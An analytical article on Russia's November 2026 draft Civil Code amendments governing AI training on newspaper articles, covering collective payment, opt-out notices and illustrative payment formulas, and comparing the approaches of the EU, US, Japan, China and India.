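Parlamentskaya Gazeta's account of the draft that the council considered on 12 November did not mention the payment. On 17 November, Vedomosti reported that rights holders would not receive retrospective payments. According to Sostav's summary of that report, this was because the law would not apply retroactively and the compensation was technically difficult to calculate.

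The first explanation, the lack of retroactive effect, is not sufficient by itself. Under Article 4 of the Civil Code, civil legislation generally applies only to relations that arise after it takes effect, but parliament can make an exception by expressly providing for one in the law. The council could have recommended such a provision but chose not to.

The Constitution contains better legal arguments against the payment. Article 54 forbids retroactive laws that create or increase liability, and Article 57 forbids retroactive laws that impose new taxes. If a court had seen the one-off payment as a punishment for past copying, or as the tax APKIT feared, developers would have had a strong case against it.

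Rights holders could have answered that copying works to train a model probably already required consent, so the law would only have set a price for something developers should have paid for at the time. This argument is reasonable where a company copied a newspaper archive without asking. It fails where a developer had a licence or trained on texts whose copyright had expired, because a general payment would have charged that developer for lawful conduct. An exemption for lawful training could have solved this, but developers would then have needed records to prove that they qualified.

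Lawyers consulted by Vedomosti added that the payment would have created unpredictable financial risks for developers. The risks were unpredictable because the government had yet to decide the amount, and a cap in the law would have removed much of the uncertainty. Lawsuits are hardly more predictable, because the compensation courts award can vary widely. If the payment had settled past claims, it could have made developers' costs easier to predict.

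### Could anyone trace the works?

The practical explanation is more persuasive. Kommersant reports that developers do not have complete information about which materials they used to train a particular model. Without that information, nobody can calculate a payment for each work or identify everyone who should be paid.

Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the same point in more detail on Techdirt in June 2026. He was writing about a similar duty in a California bill, opposed by the foundation, that would make developers list the registered works they train on. He argued that developers could not comply because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works, and ownership information on the open web is often missing or impossible to verify. The problem is real, and it is greater in Russia, where copyright arises without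 registration, so no official list could be complete.

Companies that build on foreign models face a further difficulty. A Russian developer that adapted a Chinese model may know exactly which articles it added, but it cannot find out what the Chinese company used before that.

Newspapers are easier to trace than most rights holders. Developers often store the web address of each page they collect, so a company that still has its dataset could count the pages from Kommersant's site in an afternoon. The count would miss Kommersant articles taken from other sites and include agency reports the newspaper did not own, but it would be accurate enough for negotiating a price.

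Kommersant reports only that developers cannot *always* reconstruct the data, so some of it may be recoverable. The council could have limited the payment to works that appear in surviving records. That would also have been unfair, because it would have charged developers that kept careful records and exempted those that had deleted theirs. Companies that expected such a rule would also have had a reason to delete their records before it took effect.

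A general levy avoids that problem, but at a low rate it would bring newspapers little money. If developers had earned 10 billion roubles from AI services before the amendments took effect, a 1% levy would raise 100 million roubles. If newspapers received a tenth of that and 1,000 titles shared it equally, each would get 10,000 roubles, the minimum a court can award for one article. Dividing the money by audience size would give large newspapers more and a district weekly almost nothing.

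The lack of records was therefore a good reason to reject payment for each work, but not to reject every kind of payment. The objection is also stronger for past training than for future training, because developers can't recover records they never kept, while the government can require them to start recording their sources in 2027. The council kept compulsory payment for future training.

The developers won the argument about past training, but the November draft did not include their request that the Civil Code allow free training. This looks like a compromise, though neither Kommersant nor Sostav describes it as one.

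### Lawsuits over past training

Dropping the payment did not make earlier training lawful. Kommersant and Sostav report that authors can still go to court if developers broke the rules in force at the time. Those rules predate the AI law, whose training exception is not yet in force. Even if parliament had accepted the alliance's counter-proposal, it would not have protected developers from these claims unless it expressly covered past training.

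The gaps in developers' data now hurt the newspapers, because having lost or deleted a dataset helps a developer in a lawsuit. Under the August proposal, the government would have had to find a way to pay rights holders despite these gaps.

Publishers also have limited time to sue. Under the Civil Code, a claimant generally has three years from the day it learned, or should have learned, of the infringement and the defendant's identity, and no more than ten years from the infringement itself. If Vedomosti already knew which companies were copying its subscriber-only articles when Tanzilya Gurdina complained about them in June 2026, it would have to sue over that copying by June 2029 at the latest. A publisher that first finds its articles in a model's answers in 2028 would probably have until 2031, unless the developer showed that the publisher should have noticed earlier.

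Developers now have some reason to copy what they want before 1 March 2027, while there is no compulsory payment. They may lose that advantage if they keep the files, because the November draft treats storing works for training as a separate use. A developer that still had a newspaper's archive on its servers in April 2027 could need permission or have to pay to keep it. One that had trained its model and deleted the archive before March could be sued only over the original copying, which the newspaper would find harder to prove.

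## The November 2026 draft: licences, collective payment and refusal

The Codification Council's draft would give developers three legal ways to use a newspaper's articles for AI from 1 March 2027. They could sign a contract with the publisher, rely on a public permission it had already given, or pay a collective management organisation without asking the publisher. Publishers could object by posting a notice on that organisation's website. The council discussed the draft on 12 November. On 18 November, Kommersant reported that the council had approved it and that it would go to the Duma.

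### The conflict with the Civil Code

The draft is meant to resolve a conflict that Lidia Mikheeva pointed out in July. Law 243-FZ limits exclusive rights, but Article 1229 of the Civil Code allows only the Code itself to set such limits. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the council added in November that the Constitution guarantees the protection of intellectual property.

To fix this by adding a training exception to the Code, the government would have needed a second bill alongside its AI bill. Article 3 of the Code lets parliament amend it only through a separate law, which cannot also change other statutes or regulate another subject.

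The conflict would matter as soon as somebody sued. Suppose the developer of a national model copies a newspaper's open articles in April 2027, relying on Law 243-FZ as it now stands. The newspaper can cite Article 1229 and Article 3, which requires civil-law rules in other statutes to comply with the Code. The developer can reply that parliament passed the AI law later and wrote the exception specifically for training, and that, according to the Constitutional Court, one federal law does not automatically outrank another. Neither side could be confident of winning, and the developer might learn only after paying to train the model that it had needed consent.

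Putting the rule in the Code would end that argument. Adding payment would also help the exception meet the three-step test, because compensating rights holders reduces the harm to their interests.

Parliament would still have to repeal or rewrite the exception in Law 243-FZ. Otherwise, two laws taking effect on the same day would contradict each other on whether Sberbank had to pay for an article. The repeal would need its own bill because of the rule on separate laws. Neither Parlamentskaya Gazeta nor Kommersant mentions one.

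### What would count as using a work

The draft would count digitising, storing or processing works, or converting them into a machine-readable format, as use of those works if done to train or operate neural networks. This would apply to text, images, audio and video, and to related rights as well as copyright.

These acts correspond closely to the stages of building a dataset. The scraped copy, the cleaned version and the file of tokens would each need a legal basis, and it would no longer matter much whether a copy was "short-term". The draft also rejects the theory behind Law 243-FZ, that training merely applies a work's contents. Nikiforov, who works at Yandex, asked in *Копировать нельзя обучать* (2025) whether the exclusive right covers every interaction with a work, and the council's position is that it covers the acts listed in the draft.

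The words "and operation" may be the most important part of the definition for newspapers, because they would apparently cover a chatbot looking up an article to answer a question, which Law 243-FZ does not. A newspaper could then use the same rule to demand payment for articles used in answers as well as in training.

The draft offers all three routes for the whole range of uses, so a developer might be able to feed today's articles into its chatbot without consent, as long as it paid the collective organisation. Newspapers that hoped to sell this access themselves, as some foreign publishers do, would have to refuse first. Showing readers long passages of an article would probably still need separate permission, because displaying a text to the public is a different use from storing or processing it.

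The Code already lets citizens copy works for personal purposes, and the draft amendments would confirm that this includes working with AI programs and models. A subscriber could paste an article into a chatbot and ask for a summary. Someone training a small model at home for their own use would probably be covered too.

A chatbot company might stretch this rule by arguing that its users, not the company, make the copy when they ask about the news. That argument is plausible when a user uploads an article, but much weaker when the company's own software finds and copies it. The final text should make this distinction clear.

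### A contract or an open licence

Newspapers asked for the contract route in May, when they insisted on licensing agreements, according to Business Magazine. Publishers can already sign such contracts, but the draft would give developers a clearer reason to want them by establishing that training counts as using a work.

But collective payment would limit what a publisher could charge. If a developer can use an archive by paying the organisation the equivalent of 5 million roubles, it has little reason to pay the newspaper 8 million for the same text. The newspaper could get a higher price by offering something extra, such as clean files, articles from behind its paywall or immediate access to new stories. It could also post a refusal, after which developers would need a contract to use its work legally.

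An open licence is a standing offer that anyone can accept by using the work on the stated terms. Article 1286.1 of the Code already provides for such licences, which are free unless they state otherwise. Sostav describes this route as free use with the author's public permission.

Few commercial newspapers are likely to give their archives away like this. The route suits universities, government press offices and authors who want their work used as widely as possible. Existing open licences could cause difficulties because many require credit to the author or forbid commercial use. A company selling access to a chatbot could not rely on a non-commercial licence, and it would struggle to credit one essay among millions of training texts. A short standard licence written for AI training would avoid these problems.

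### How collective management works in Russia

The remaining route would let developers use works without consent if they pay "compensatory remuneration". Accredited collective management organisations would collect and distribute the money, and the government would set the payment procedure.

Such organisations exist because some uses are too numerous to license one by one. A café that plays music all day cannot negotiate with every composer, so it pays one organisation, which deducts its costs and divides the rest among the composers. Under Article 1243 of the Code, users must report what they have used if the organisation asks.

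An ordinary collective management organisation represents only rights holders who have agreed to it. A state-accredited organisation can also collect for those who have no contract with it, and the state accredits only one organisation in each field. These rights holders can withdraw by written notice, so refusal by notice would not be new in Russian law.

Article 1244 lists six fields in which an organisation can obtain accreditation:

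- public performance and broadcasting of music
- composers' payments when somebody shows or broadcasts a film containing their music
- resale of artworks and of authors' manuscripts
- private copying of recordings and films
- performers' payments for the public use of recordings
- record producers' payments for the same use

None of these fields covers newspaper articles, so no accredited organisation collects payment for news publishers' texts. An organisation without accreditation could represent newspapers that signed up with it, but it could not collect for the rest. Parliament would probably have to add a field for AI, and the state would have to choose an organisation to run it.

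The Russian Union of Right Holders is an obvious candidate to collect the payments because it already collects the levy on recording equipment. It knows how to collect from large companies, but it works in music and film. Newspapers might prefer their own organisation, like the Danish publishers' DPCMO. But if the state accredited only one body for all AI training, newspapers would have to share it with record companies and film studios, which have more experience of collective payment.

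### The equipment levy as a model

In June, Igor Drozdov proposed adapting this 1% levy to AI, Vedomosti reported. Under Article 1245, 40% of the money goes to authors, 30% to performers and 30% to the producers of recordings and films. Within each group, shares are supposed to follow actual use. Since nobody records what people copy at home, the organisation has to estimate use from other information.

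The levy does not pay for text. If someone saves a song and a newspaper article on the same laptop, the composer may receive a tiny share of the levy, but the journalist and the newspaper receive nothing.

Copying the levy directly would work badly for AI. If importers paid it on servers, a hospital buying machines to analyse scans would bear part of the cost, while a chatbot developer that rented computing power abroad might pay nothing. A charge on revenue from generative AI would fall more directly on the companies that profit from other people's works.

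Outside Russia, *A statutory compensation model for AI training* (Madera, 2025) also proposes basing payment for training on copy levies. Because a levy gives little information about whose work a developer used, the main question becomes how to divide the money.

The draft does not commit Russia to a levy, and the government could choose another basis for the payment.

### Three newspapers share a payment

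The following figures are invented and ignore the organisation's costs. Suppose developers pay 10 million roubles into a pool for one year and three publishers are entitled to share it: a news site that publishes many short reports, a national daily, and a regional weekly that runs long features.

| | News site | National daily | Regional weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles in the archive | 60,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
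| Average length | 150 words | 600 words | 900 words |
| Total words | 9 million | 18 million | 9 million |
| Monthly readers | 3 million | 6.8 million | 200,000 |
| **Payment by number of articles** | 6 million roubles | 3 million | 1 million |
| **Payment by length** | 2.5 million roubles | 5 million | 2.5 million |
| **Payment by audience** | 3 million roubles | 6.8 million | 200,000 |

The weekly would receive more than twelve times as much under the length rule as under the audience rule for the same work. The news site would want the organisation to count articles, and the daily would want it to count readers.

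Counting articles needs the least information. Each publisher could submit a list of web addresses, and the organisation would remove duplicates and agency reports. But publishers could earn more by splitting one story into five. They would also earn money from items that copyright does not protect, such as a two-sentence report of the central bank's key rate. If half of the news site's articles were unprotected and the organisation excluded them, the site and the daily would each receive about 4.3 million roubles and the weekly about 1.4 million. Somebody would first have to sort the 60,000 items, and it is hard to automate the law's test of whether a report is "exclusively" informative.

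Payment by length requires the texts themselves, or at least a reliable word count. It reflects training more closely, since a model processes more tokens from a long article than from a short one. It would reward padding, though probably not enough to change how newspapers write. It also pays the same for 900 words of original reporting as for 900 words of a reprinted speech.

The archive does not contain audience figures, so the organisation would need an independent measurement of each site's readers, with automated visits removed. Dividing payments by audience has little to do with training, because a model does not learn more from an article that many people have read. A better argument for the rule is that a popular newspaper has more readers to lose to chatbots. Yet a newspaper that lost its readers would receive a smaller share the following year, although it would need the money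 more.

All three rules base payment on what publishers have in their archives, so the news site and the weekly would be paid even if the developers had copied only the daily's articles. Basing payment on actual use would require developers to record the source of each text they trained on.

A mixed formula could protect small titles. If the organisation divided 1.5 million roubles equally and shared the remaining 8.5 million by audience, the weekly would receive 670,000 roubles instead of 200,000, and the daily's share would fall from 6.8 million to about 6.3 million. If the pool contained a thousand small titles instead of one, the equal part would have to be much larger to make any difference to them.

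The result also depends on whether the pool shrinks when a publisher leaves. Suppose the national daily refuses collective use in order to sell its own licences, and the organisation pays by length. If developers owe a fixed percentage of their revenue, the pool stays at 10 million roubles, and the news site and the weekly get 5 million each. If developers pay per word, the pool falls to 5 million, and the two remaining publishers still receive 2.5 million each. Developers would have good reason to object to a fixed percentage, because they would keep paying the full amount for fewer articles and pay the daily separately.

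### Refusal by notice, and what silence would mean

Under the draft, a newspaper that posted no notice would be allowing developers to use its work in return for collective payment. Law 243-FZ also treats silence as permission to use open articles, but it lets developers use them for free.

This is not always an improvement. As reported, the draft does not limit collective payment to sovereign and national models, so any developer could apparently use it. The table shows the position of a newspaper that has put its articles on an open site and done nothing else.

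| Who wants to train on the articles | Law 243-FZ without the amendments | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a sovereign or national model | Needs no consent and pays nothing | Needs no consent but must pay |
| Other Russian developer | Needs consent | Needs no consent but must pay |
| Foreign developer | Needs consent | Probably the same, though collecting the money would be difficult |

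A newspaper that stayed silent would receive money from Sberbank or Yandex if their models qualified for a status. In exchange, other developers would no longer have to ask its permission first. This is probably a good deal for a district weekly that no developer would ever have approached. A business daily with a valuable archive would do better to refuse and negotiate.

Even the weekly might have to come forward to be paid, because the organisation would need its bank details, proof of its rights and perhaps a list of its articles. If the weekly never did so, its share could eventually go to others.

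A notice has some advantages over the technical refusal in Law 243-FZ. It could apply to the article itself, not just the tagged page, so a developer could not avoid it by collecting the same text from an aggregator. Because storage would count as a use, the notice might also affect copies that developers already hold.

How well the refusal system works will depend on details that the government or the organisation still has to settle. A daily newspaper cannot reasonably file a notice for each article, so it needs one notice that covers everything on its site, including future work. Developers need a machine-readable list with web addresses or other identifiers that let them match a refusal to a text, and they need to know how quickly they must act on it.

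Reports differ on who may refuse. Parlamentskaya Gazeta refers to authors, while Sostav and Kommersant refer to rights holders. The difference matters because the newspaper normally holds the rights to a staff reporter's article. A freelance columnist who has kept her copyright should be able to refuse even if the newspaper accepts payment, and the list would need to record her article separately.

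The organisation would have a conflict of interest because it would run the list of refusals while covering its costs from the payments it collected. Each refusal could reduce the payments it manages. A state-run register, or a duty to publish every notice within a few days, would reduce the risk.

Rights holders could also challenge the notice under the Berne Convention, which forbids countries to make copyright depend on formalities. They could argue that requiring authors to post a notice before they can refuse a use is, in effect, a formality. The government could answer that copyright would still arise automatically and that the notice would affect only one kind of use. The right to payment strengthens that answer, because authors who did nothing would still have it.

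### AI labels and human authorship

The draft would also require labels on material made by generative neural networks, restoring a duty that the government removed from its AI bill in June. According to www1.ru, the June text required developers and platforms only to give users a way to apply a label.

A labelling rule would be hard to apply to newspaper articles that AI helped produce but did not write. A market report that software generates from share prices would clearly need a label, but it is less clear whether a machine translation corrected by an editor would, or an interview shortened by a chatbot. If the rule covered every use of AI, most articles would soon carry the same label, and readers would learn little from it.

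The rule on rights is closer to existing law. Rights in AI-generated results would arise only if a person had made a creative contribution. Published accounts of the draft do not state how much a person must contribute, a gap Mikheeva had also found in Law 243-FZ.

Vitaly Kalyatin, a professor at the state private law research centre, doubts that new legislation is necessary. He told the legal news agency RAPSI in *Нормы ГК РФ позволяют урегулировать права в медиапроектах с ИИ* (2026) that the Civil Code's existing mechanisms can settle rights in creative projects that use AI. This seems right for most newsroom work. A reporter who interviews six people and uses AI to tidy the draft is plainly the author, while an editor who types "write 300 words on today's exchange rate" and publishes the answer probably is not. New legislation would help mainly if it gave courts a way to decide the cases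 between these two.

Both rules could affect the payment pool. If the organisation paid by number of articles, a publisher could generate thousands with AI and claim payment for each. The test of human contribution would give the organisation a reason to reject these articles, and labels would help it find them.

### Objections after the council's meeting

The draft omits the free-training rule that, according to Vesti, the AI Alliance requested in August. On 26 November, according to Vedomosti, rights holders were demanding payment for training, while developers still warned of higher costs and restricted access to data. The warning about access is hard to reconcile with the collective route, which would open every published work to developers unless its owner refused. Small developers, which Law 243-FZ leaves without an exception, would gain the most. Access would become a serious problem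 if the largest publishers all refused and then asked for more than small companies could pay.

The cost would depend on the payment formula. A low percentage of AI revenue would be a modest expense, but a fee for each text could add up to an enormous sum, since training sets contain millions of texts.

Rights holders also have reasons to be dissatisfied. In July, the book, music and animation associations complained that it would be up to them to forbid AI training, and under the draft it still would be. Sukhanov, the Moscow State University scholar who criticised the March draft, objected to letting AI developers use works without a contract. Collective payment would address the complaint that authors receive nothing, but authors would still have no contract and no control over the price.

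Pavel Krasheninnikov, the council's chair, defended the draft as a balance that would give developers lawful access to large collections of data, and creators fair compensation and an "unconditional right" to forbid the use of their work. That right would not be quite unconditional, since creators would have to find the correct website and post a notice there. Still, the draft would give publishers considerably more than Law 243-FZ does, and it would give most developers a legal route that they do not have now.

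### From the council to the Duma

The council can recommend a bill but cannot introduce one. Krasheninnikov could introduce it himself because he is also a Duma deputy, but as of early December 2026 there are no reports that he or anyone else has done so.

The Duma passed Law 243-FZ in two days, so it could still pass the amendments before 1 March 2027. Setting up the system will probably take longer. The government has to write the payment procedure, the state has to accredit an organisation, and the organisation has to build a website for refusals. If the amendments took effect before the system was ready, developers would have nobody to pay and publishers would have nowhere to post their refusals. A developer might then copy a newspaper's archive and promise to pay later, while the newspaper argued that the developer needed a contract because collective payment was not yet available. A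 transitional rule requiring consent until the organisation started work would prevent that dispute.

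## How other countries treat AI training on news

Russians on different sides of the dispute have looked abroad for examples to follow. Elena Pavlova of the Codification Council's working group cited Chinese rights exchanges, and the lawyer Alexander Zhuravlev mentioned foreign rules in his Kommersant interview. In September, ComNews reported in *Минюст США встал на сторону OpenAI в споре об авторских правах* (2026) that the US government was backing OpenAI against The New York Times, and asked Russian lawyers what data developers could train on in Russia.

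The table compares the rules in four places and a proposal in India.

| | Who may train without asking | Can a publisher refuse? | Is anyone paid? | Closest Russian text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Anyone with lawful access to the work | Yes, in machine-readable form | Not under the exception | The AI Alliance's August proposal |
| United States | Anyone whose copying a court finds fair | No, but it can block access | Only through contracts, settlements or court awards | None |
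| Japan | Anyone who does not copy the work for its expression | Not by notice alone | No | March draft |
| China | Nobody has an express exception | Yes, to the extent that training needs consent | By contract | Civil Code without Law 243-FZ |
| India (proposal) | Anyone with lawful access | No | Yes, through a central body | November draft, without the right to refuse |

### The European Union's exception

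Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including commercial companies, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining. The directive defines this as automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". The March draft listed the same three things in the same order, so its drafters had probably read the directive. They left out the directive's main protection for publishers, the right to opt their works out of mining.

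A publisher that reserves rights in its open articles must do so in machine-readable form, and a commercial developer then needs the publisher's permission. Article 3 contains a separate exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research, and publishers cannot opt out of it. Neither exception provides for payment.

The AI Alliance's August proposal is the closest Russian equivalent to Article 4, because it would apparently have let every developer train for free unless rights holders refused. Law 243-FZ is narrower. It permits only "short-term recording", while the directive lets developers keep copies for as long as the mining requires.

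German courts have applied the exception to some AI copying but not all. In the LAION case, Hamburg's higher regional court ruled in December 2025 that the exception covered downloading a photograph to check it against its description. The photo agency's website had forbidden automated downloading in ordinary prose, which the court did not consider machine-readable by 2021 standards. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich court refused to apply the exception to song lyrics that a model had memorised, because keeping a whole text goes beyond analysing it.

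### Like Company v Google

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, is considering its first generative AI case. Like Company, a news publisher that runs free, advertising-funded websites in Hungary, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, and the judges held a hearing on 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

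On 3 November, the court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, proposed answers. He considered the two questions on training inadmissible, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. But he added that the mining exception generally permits training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The judges are deliberating and do not have to follow his advice.

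*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) accepts that training involves copying protected works and finds that the exception passes the three-step test, which Russian law also applies. Russian developers could use this finding to answer the objection that free training harms rights holders without good reason. But Szpunar was assessing a rule that lets publishers refuse, so his reasoning would support the alliance's proposal better than the March draft. He also warned that some of his views on training were provisional.

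Szpunar's approach would make it easier for publishers to refuse AI training than a strict reading of Law 243-FZ. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that he accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid reservations, and even a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. A Hungarian newspaper would therefore not have to build a barrier, though a Russian one might.

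European publishers also have practical problems with opting out. Creative Commons, which publishes standard open licences, complains in *Key Issues* (2026), its response to a European Commission consultation, that there is no agreed opt-out standard and that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposes a standard and an EU registry of refusals. Cornelißen mentions a common robots.txt signal against training that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect. Russian newspapers could adopt the same signal, but it would help them at home only if Russian developers recognised it.

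The EU's AI Act also gives publishers some help in finding out whether developers have ignored a refusal. It requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which Law 243-FZ does not. *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (Jensen, 2026) reports that News Media Europe, a publishers' association, called the official template for this summary "alarmingly superficial" and asked for a list of every scraped domain.

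### When a chatbot retells an article

Szpunar gave most weight to the questions about Gemini's answers. Anyone may use the facts in an article, but he thinks a chatbot that retrieves the article may infringe the publisher's rights in two situations. The first is when the chatbot reaches the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. The second is when its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

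Like Company's own example probably fails this test, because Gemini invented so much of its answer that it can hardly have copied the article's way of telling the story. The company had published an article about Kozsó, a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and critics who feared the dolphins would not adapt. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the article contained none of this.

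Suppose a chatbot retrieves an open article explaining why the central bank held its key rate. Under Szpunar's test, the developer would not have to pay if the chatbot restated the decision and the reasons in different words. The November draft would be stricter, because it treats processing a work to operate a neural network as a use in itself. A Russian developer might have to pay for retrieving the article even if the answer contained only facts.

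In his critique *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition law scholar Schrepel (2026) counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with Google, but he writes that no competition authority has found this. The same doubt applies to Russian newspapers that depend on Yandex for readers.

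### Payment in the EU

A second opinion by Szpunar, delivered on 19 November, concerns a Belgian law that helps press publishers negotiate payment from online services. He thinks a state may supervise the negotiations and make the services disclose the information needed to set a price. But publishers must still be able to refuse the use or allow it for free, and neither side may be forced to sign, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026).

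The Belgian law covers showing articles online, so the opinion does not settle how a state may organise payment for training. Still, the November draft would give publishers the two freedoms he wants, letting them refuse by notice or grant an open licence. Its weak point by this standard is that it binds publishers that do nothing to a price they never agreed to.

EU politicians disagree on whether to change the training exception. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen insists the exception covers AI training, while the European Parliament has been exploring compulsory licensing. One amendment in the Parliament's *Final Version CAs INI Copyright and GenAI* (2026), drafted in January, describes existing law as insufficient and calls for new licensing rules.

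Jensen, a Danish politician who wrote his report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, goes further. He wants states to declare that the mining exceptions do not cover AI training, and to presume that a company has used protected works if it does not disclose its training data. He also supports collective licences, and binding arbitration when negotiations fail. His recommendations cannot bind Russia, which left the Council of Europe in 2022. But the presumption would fix a serious weakness in the Russian texts, under which a newspaper could lose its case just because the developer had deleted the dataset.

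*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), which Meta funded, defends the EU's opt-out as a workable compromise. Biga argues that countries with strict rules lose the chance to develop models that understand their own culture and language, and that copyright can still protect authors when a model produces infringing text. His first argument is stronger for Russia than for an English-speaking country because Russian developers have fewer alternative sources of good text, which also makes Russian newspapers' archives worth paying for.

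### The United States and fair use

American law has no exception written for AI training. A judge decides whether copying was fair by considering its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. Developers therefore copy works years before they find out whether the copying was legal.

Two California judges ruled for developers in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. According to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), the settlement was approved in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta mainly because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm. He thought that in other cases, large numbers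 of AI-written works competing with the originals could defeat a fair use defence.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* presents both decisions as confirmation that training is fair use. OpenAI is a party to a similar case, and its account leaves out the pirated library and the *Kadrey* judge's warning.

The first appeal ruling went against the developer, Ross Intelligence. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over the company, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes, the summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database.

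Mills interprets the decision as a rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That would greatly help newspapers, which already sell licences. But the judges described it as an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, and Ross was using Thomson Reuters' work to compete directly with the company. A chatbot that answers questions about the news may compete with newspapers in the same way, but that is harder to argue for a general-purpose model that learns grammar from their articles.

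### Where the New York Times case stands

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and a Manhattan federal court is hearing its claims together with those of other publishers and authors. Judge Sidney Stein has dismissed some claims, and fair use is now the main issue. By early November 2026, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for his summary judgment ruling, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Summary judgment lets a judge decide an issue without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

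The Times argues that the companies' products substitute for its journalism. It wants Stein to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, whose precedents bind him, instead of the recent lower-court rulings, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Neither those rulings nor the Third Circuit's decision binds him.

The US Justice Department sided with OpenAI on 1 September, telling the court that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use and that a contrary ruling would suppress innovation and weaken national security, according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). The department also called the *Kadrey* judge's treatment of market harm "deeply flawed". The US Copyright Office had been more cautious in May 2025, when it concluded that some training would be fair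 use and some would not.

This appears to be the government's first intervention in the AI training cases, and its opinion is only advisory, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The department also distinguishes training from a model's later output, according to the American law professor Matthew Sag. Even if Stein agrees with the department, the Times could still sue over answers that copy its articles.

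ComNews reports the department's argument that compulsory licences would put American developers at a disadvantage against developers in countries that do not require them. The AI Alliance made much the same argument to Krasheninnikov in August. If every government accepts it, none will make its developers pay, because each can cite the lack of a requirement elsewhere. The filing cannot help a Russian developer in court, because Russian law has no fair use doctrine.

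American publishers have no right to opt out of fair use, so they rely on keeping crawlers away. In December 2025, Judge Stein dismissed claims by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had broken a law against bypassing technical protection by ignoring robots.txt. He did not accept that the file controls access to a site. Russian judges will face a similar question about meta-tags.

### Japan

Japan's law is the closest to the March draft. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone use a work, as far as necessary, for data analysis and other purposes that don't involve enjoying the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Reading a columnist's article counts as enjoying it, but using a program to calculate how often its words occur together does not. The provision covers commercial developers, requires no payment and does not let a publisher opt out with a simple notice.

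Japan's reasoning resembles the idea behind Law 243-FZ that a model applies the contents of a work without exploiting its text. But the Japanese exception, unlike either Russian text, excludes uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, considering the kind of work and how the developer uses it.

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained this limit in its 2024 guidance on AI. Its main example of unreasonable harm is copying a database that the owner sells for data analysis. A newspaper that offers its archive for sale as a dataset and blocks crawlers from the same articles therefore has a better case than one that only objects. A similar limit in Law 243-FZ would have helped Kommersant and other large publishers, but probably not a district weekly with no dataset to sell.

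The exception also does not cover a developer that trains a model to reproduce particular works, because the developer wants users to enjoy the expression in those works. The same objection applies to a chatbot that retrieves articles and shows readers the articles' wording. Three of Japan's largest newspapers, Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi, sued the AI search company Perplexity in August 2025 for using their articles in its answers.

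### China

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer services to the public to use training data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property rights. The rules leave open whether training on an unlicensed newspaper article breaches those rights. AI training is not on the list of permitted uses in China's copyright law. This is much like Russia's position under the Civil Code before Law 243-FZ.

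Two well-known Chinese decisions about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, concern what AI services produced. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court found that a company had infringed copyright because its service generated pictures of the character. The court refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data because the company had not trained the model. Later that year, courts in Hangzhou held a platform liable for helping users generate similar pictures, but suggested that judges should be more lenient about training than about output. Neither case is good evidence that a newspaper would win a claim over training alone.

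The voluntary rights exchanges that Pavlova described would not resolve this question either. They correspond to the contract route in the November draft, and Russia could set up such an exchange without changing the Civil Code.

### India's proposed compulsory licence

In December 2025, a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a system that resembles the collective route in the November draft. Developers would receive an automatic licence to train on all works they could lawfully access. In return, they would pay a share of the revenue from their AI systems, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. A central non-profit body would collect the money and pass it on to rights holders through the organisations that represent them.

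Under the Indian committee's proposal, a newspaper could not refuse AI training, and every developer could use its archive at the official price, even if one buyer had offered more. Under Russia's November draft, Kommersant could post a notice of refusal and negotiate its own deal. The Indian committee ruled out that choice so that developers would not have to check for refusals and large publishers could not hold out for more money.

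The Indian system has an advantage for small newspapers. No publisher could leave the pool, so the largest titles could not shrink the payments by leaving. But dividing the money would be as difficult as in Russia.

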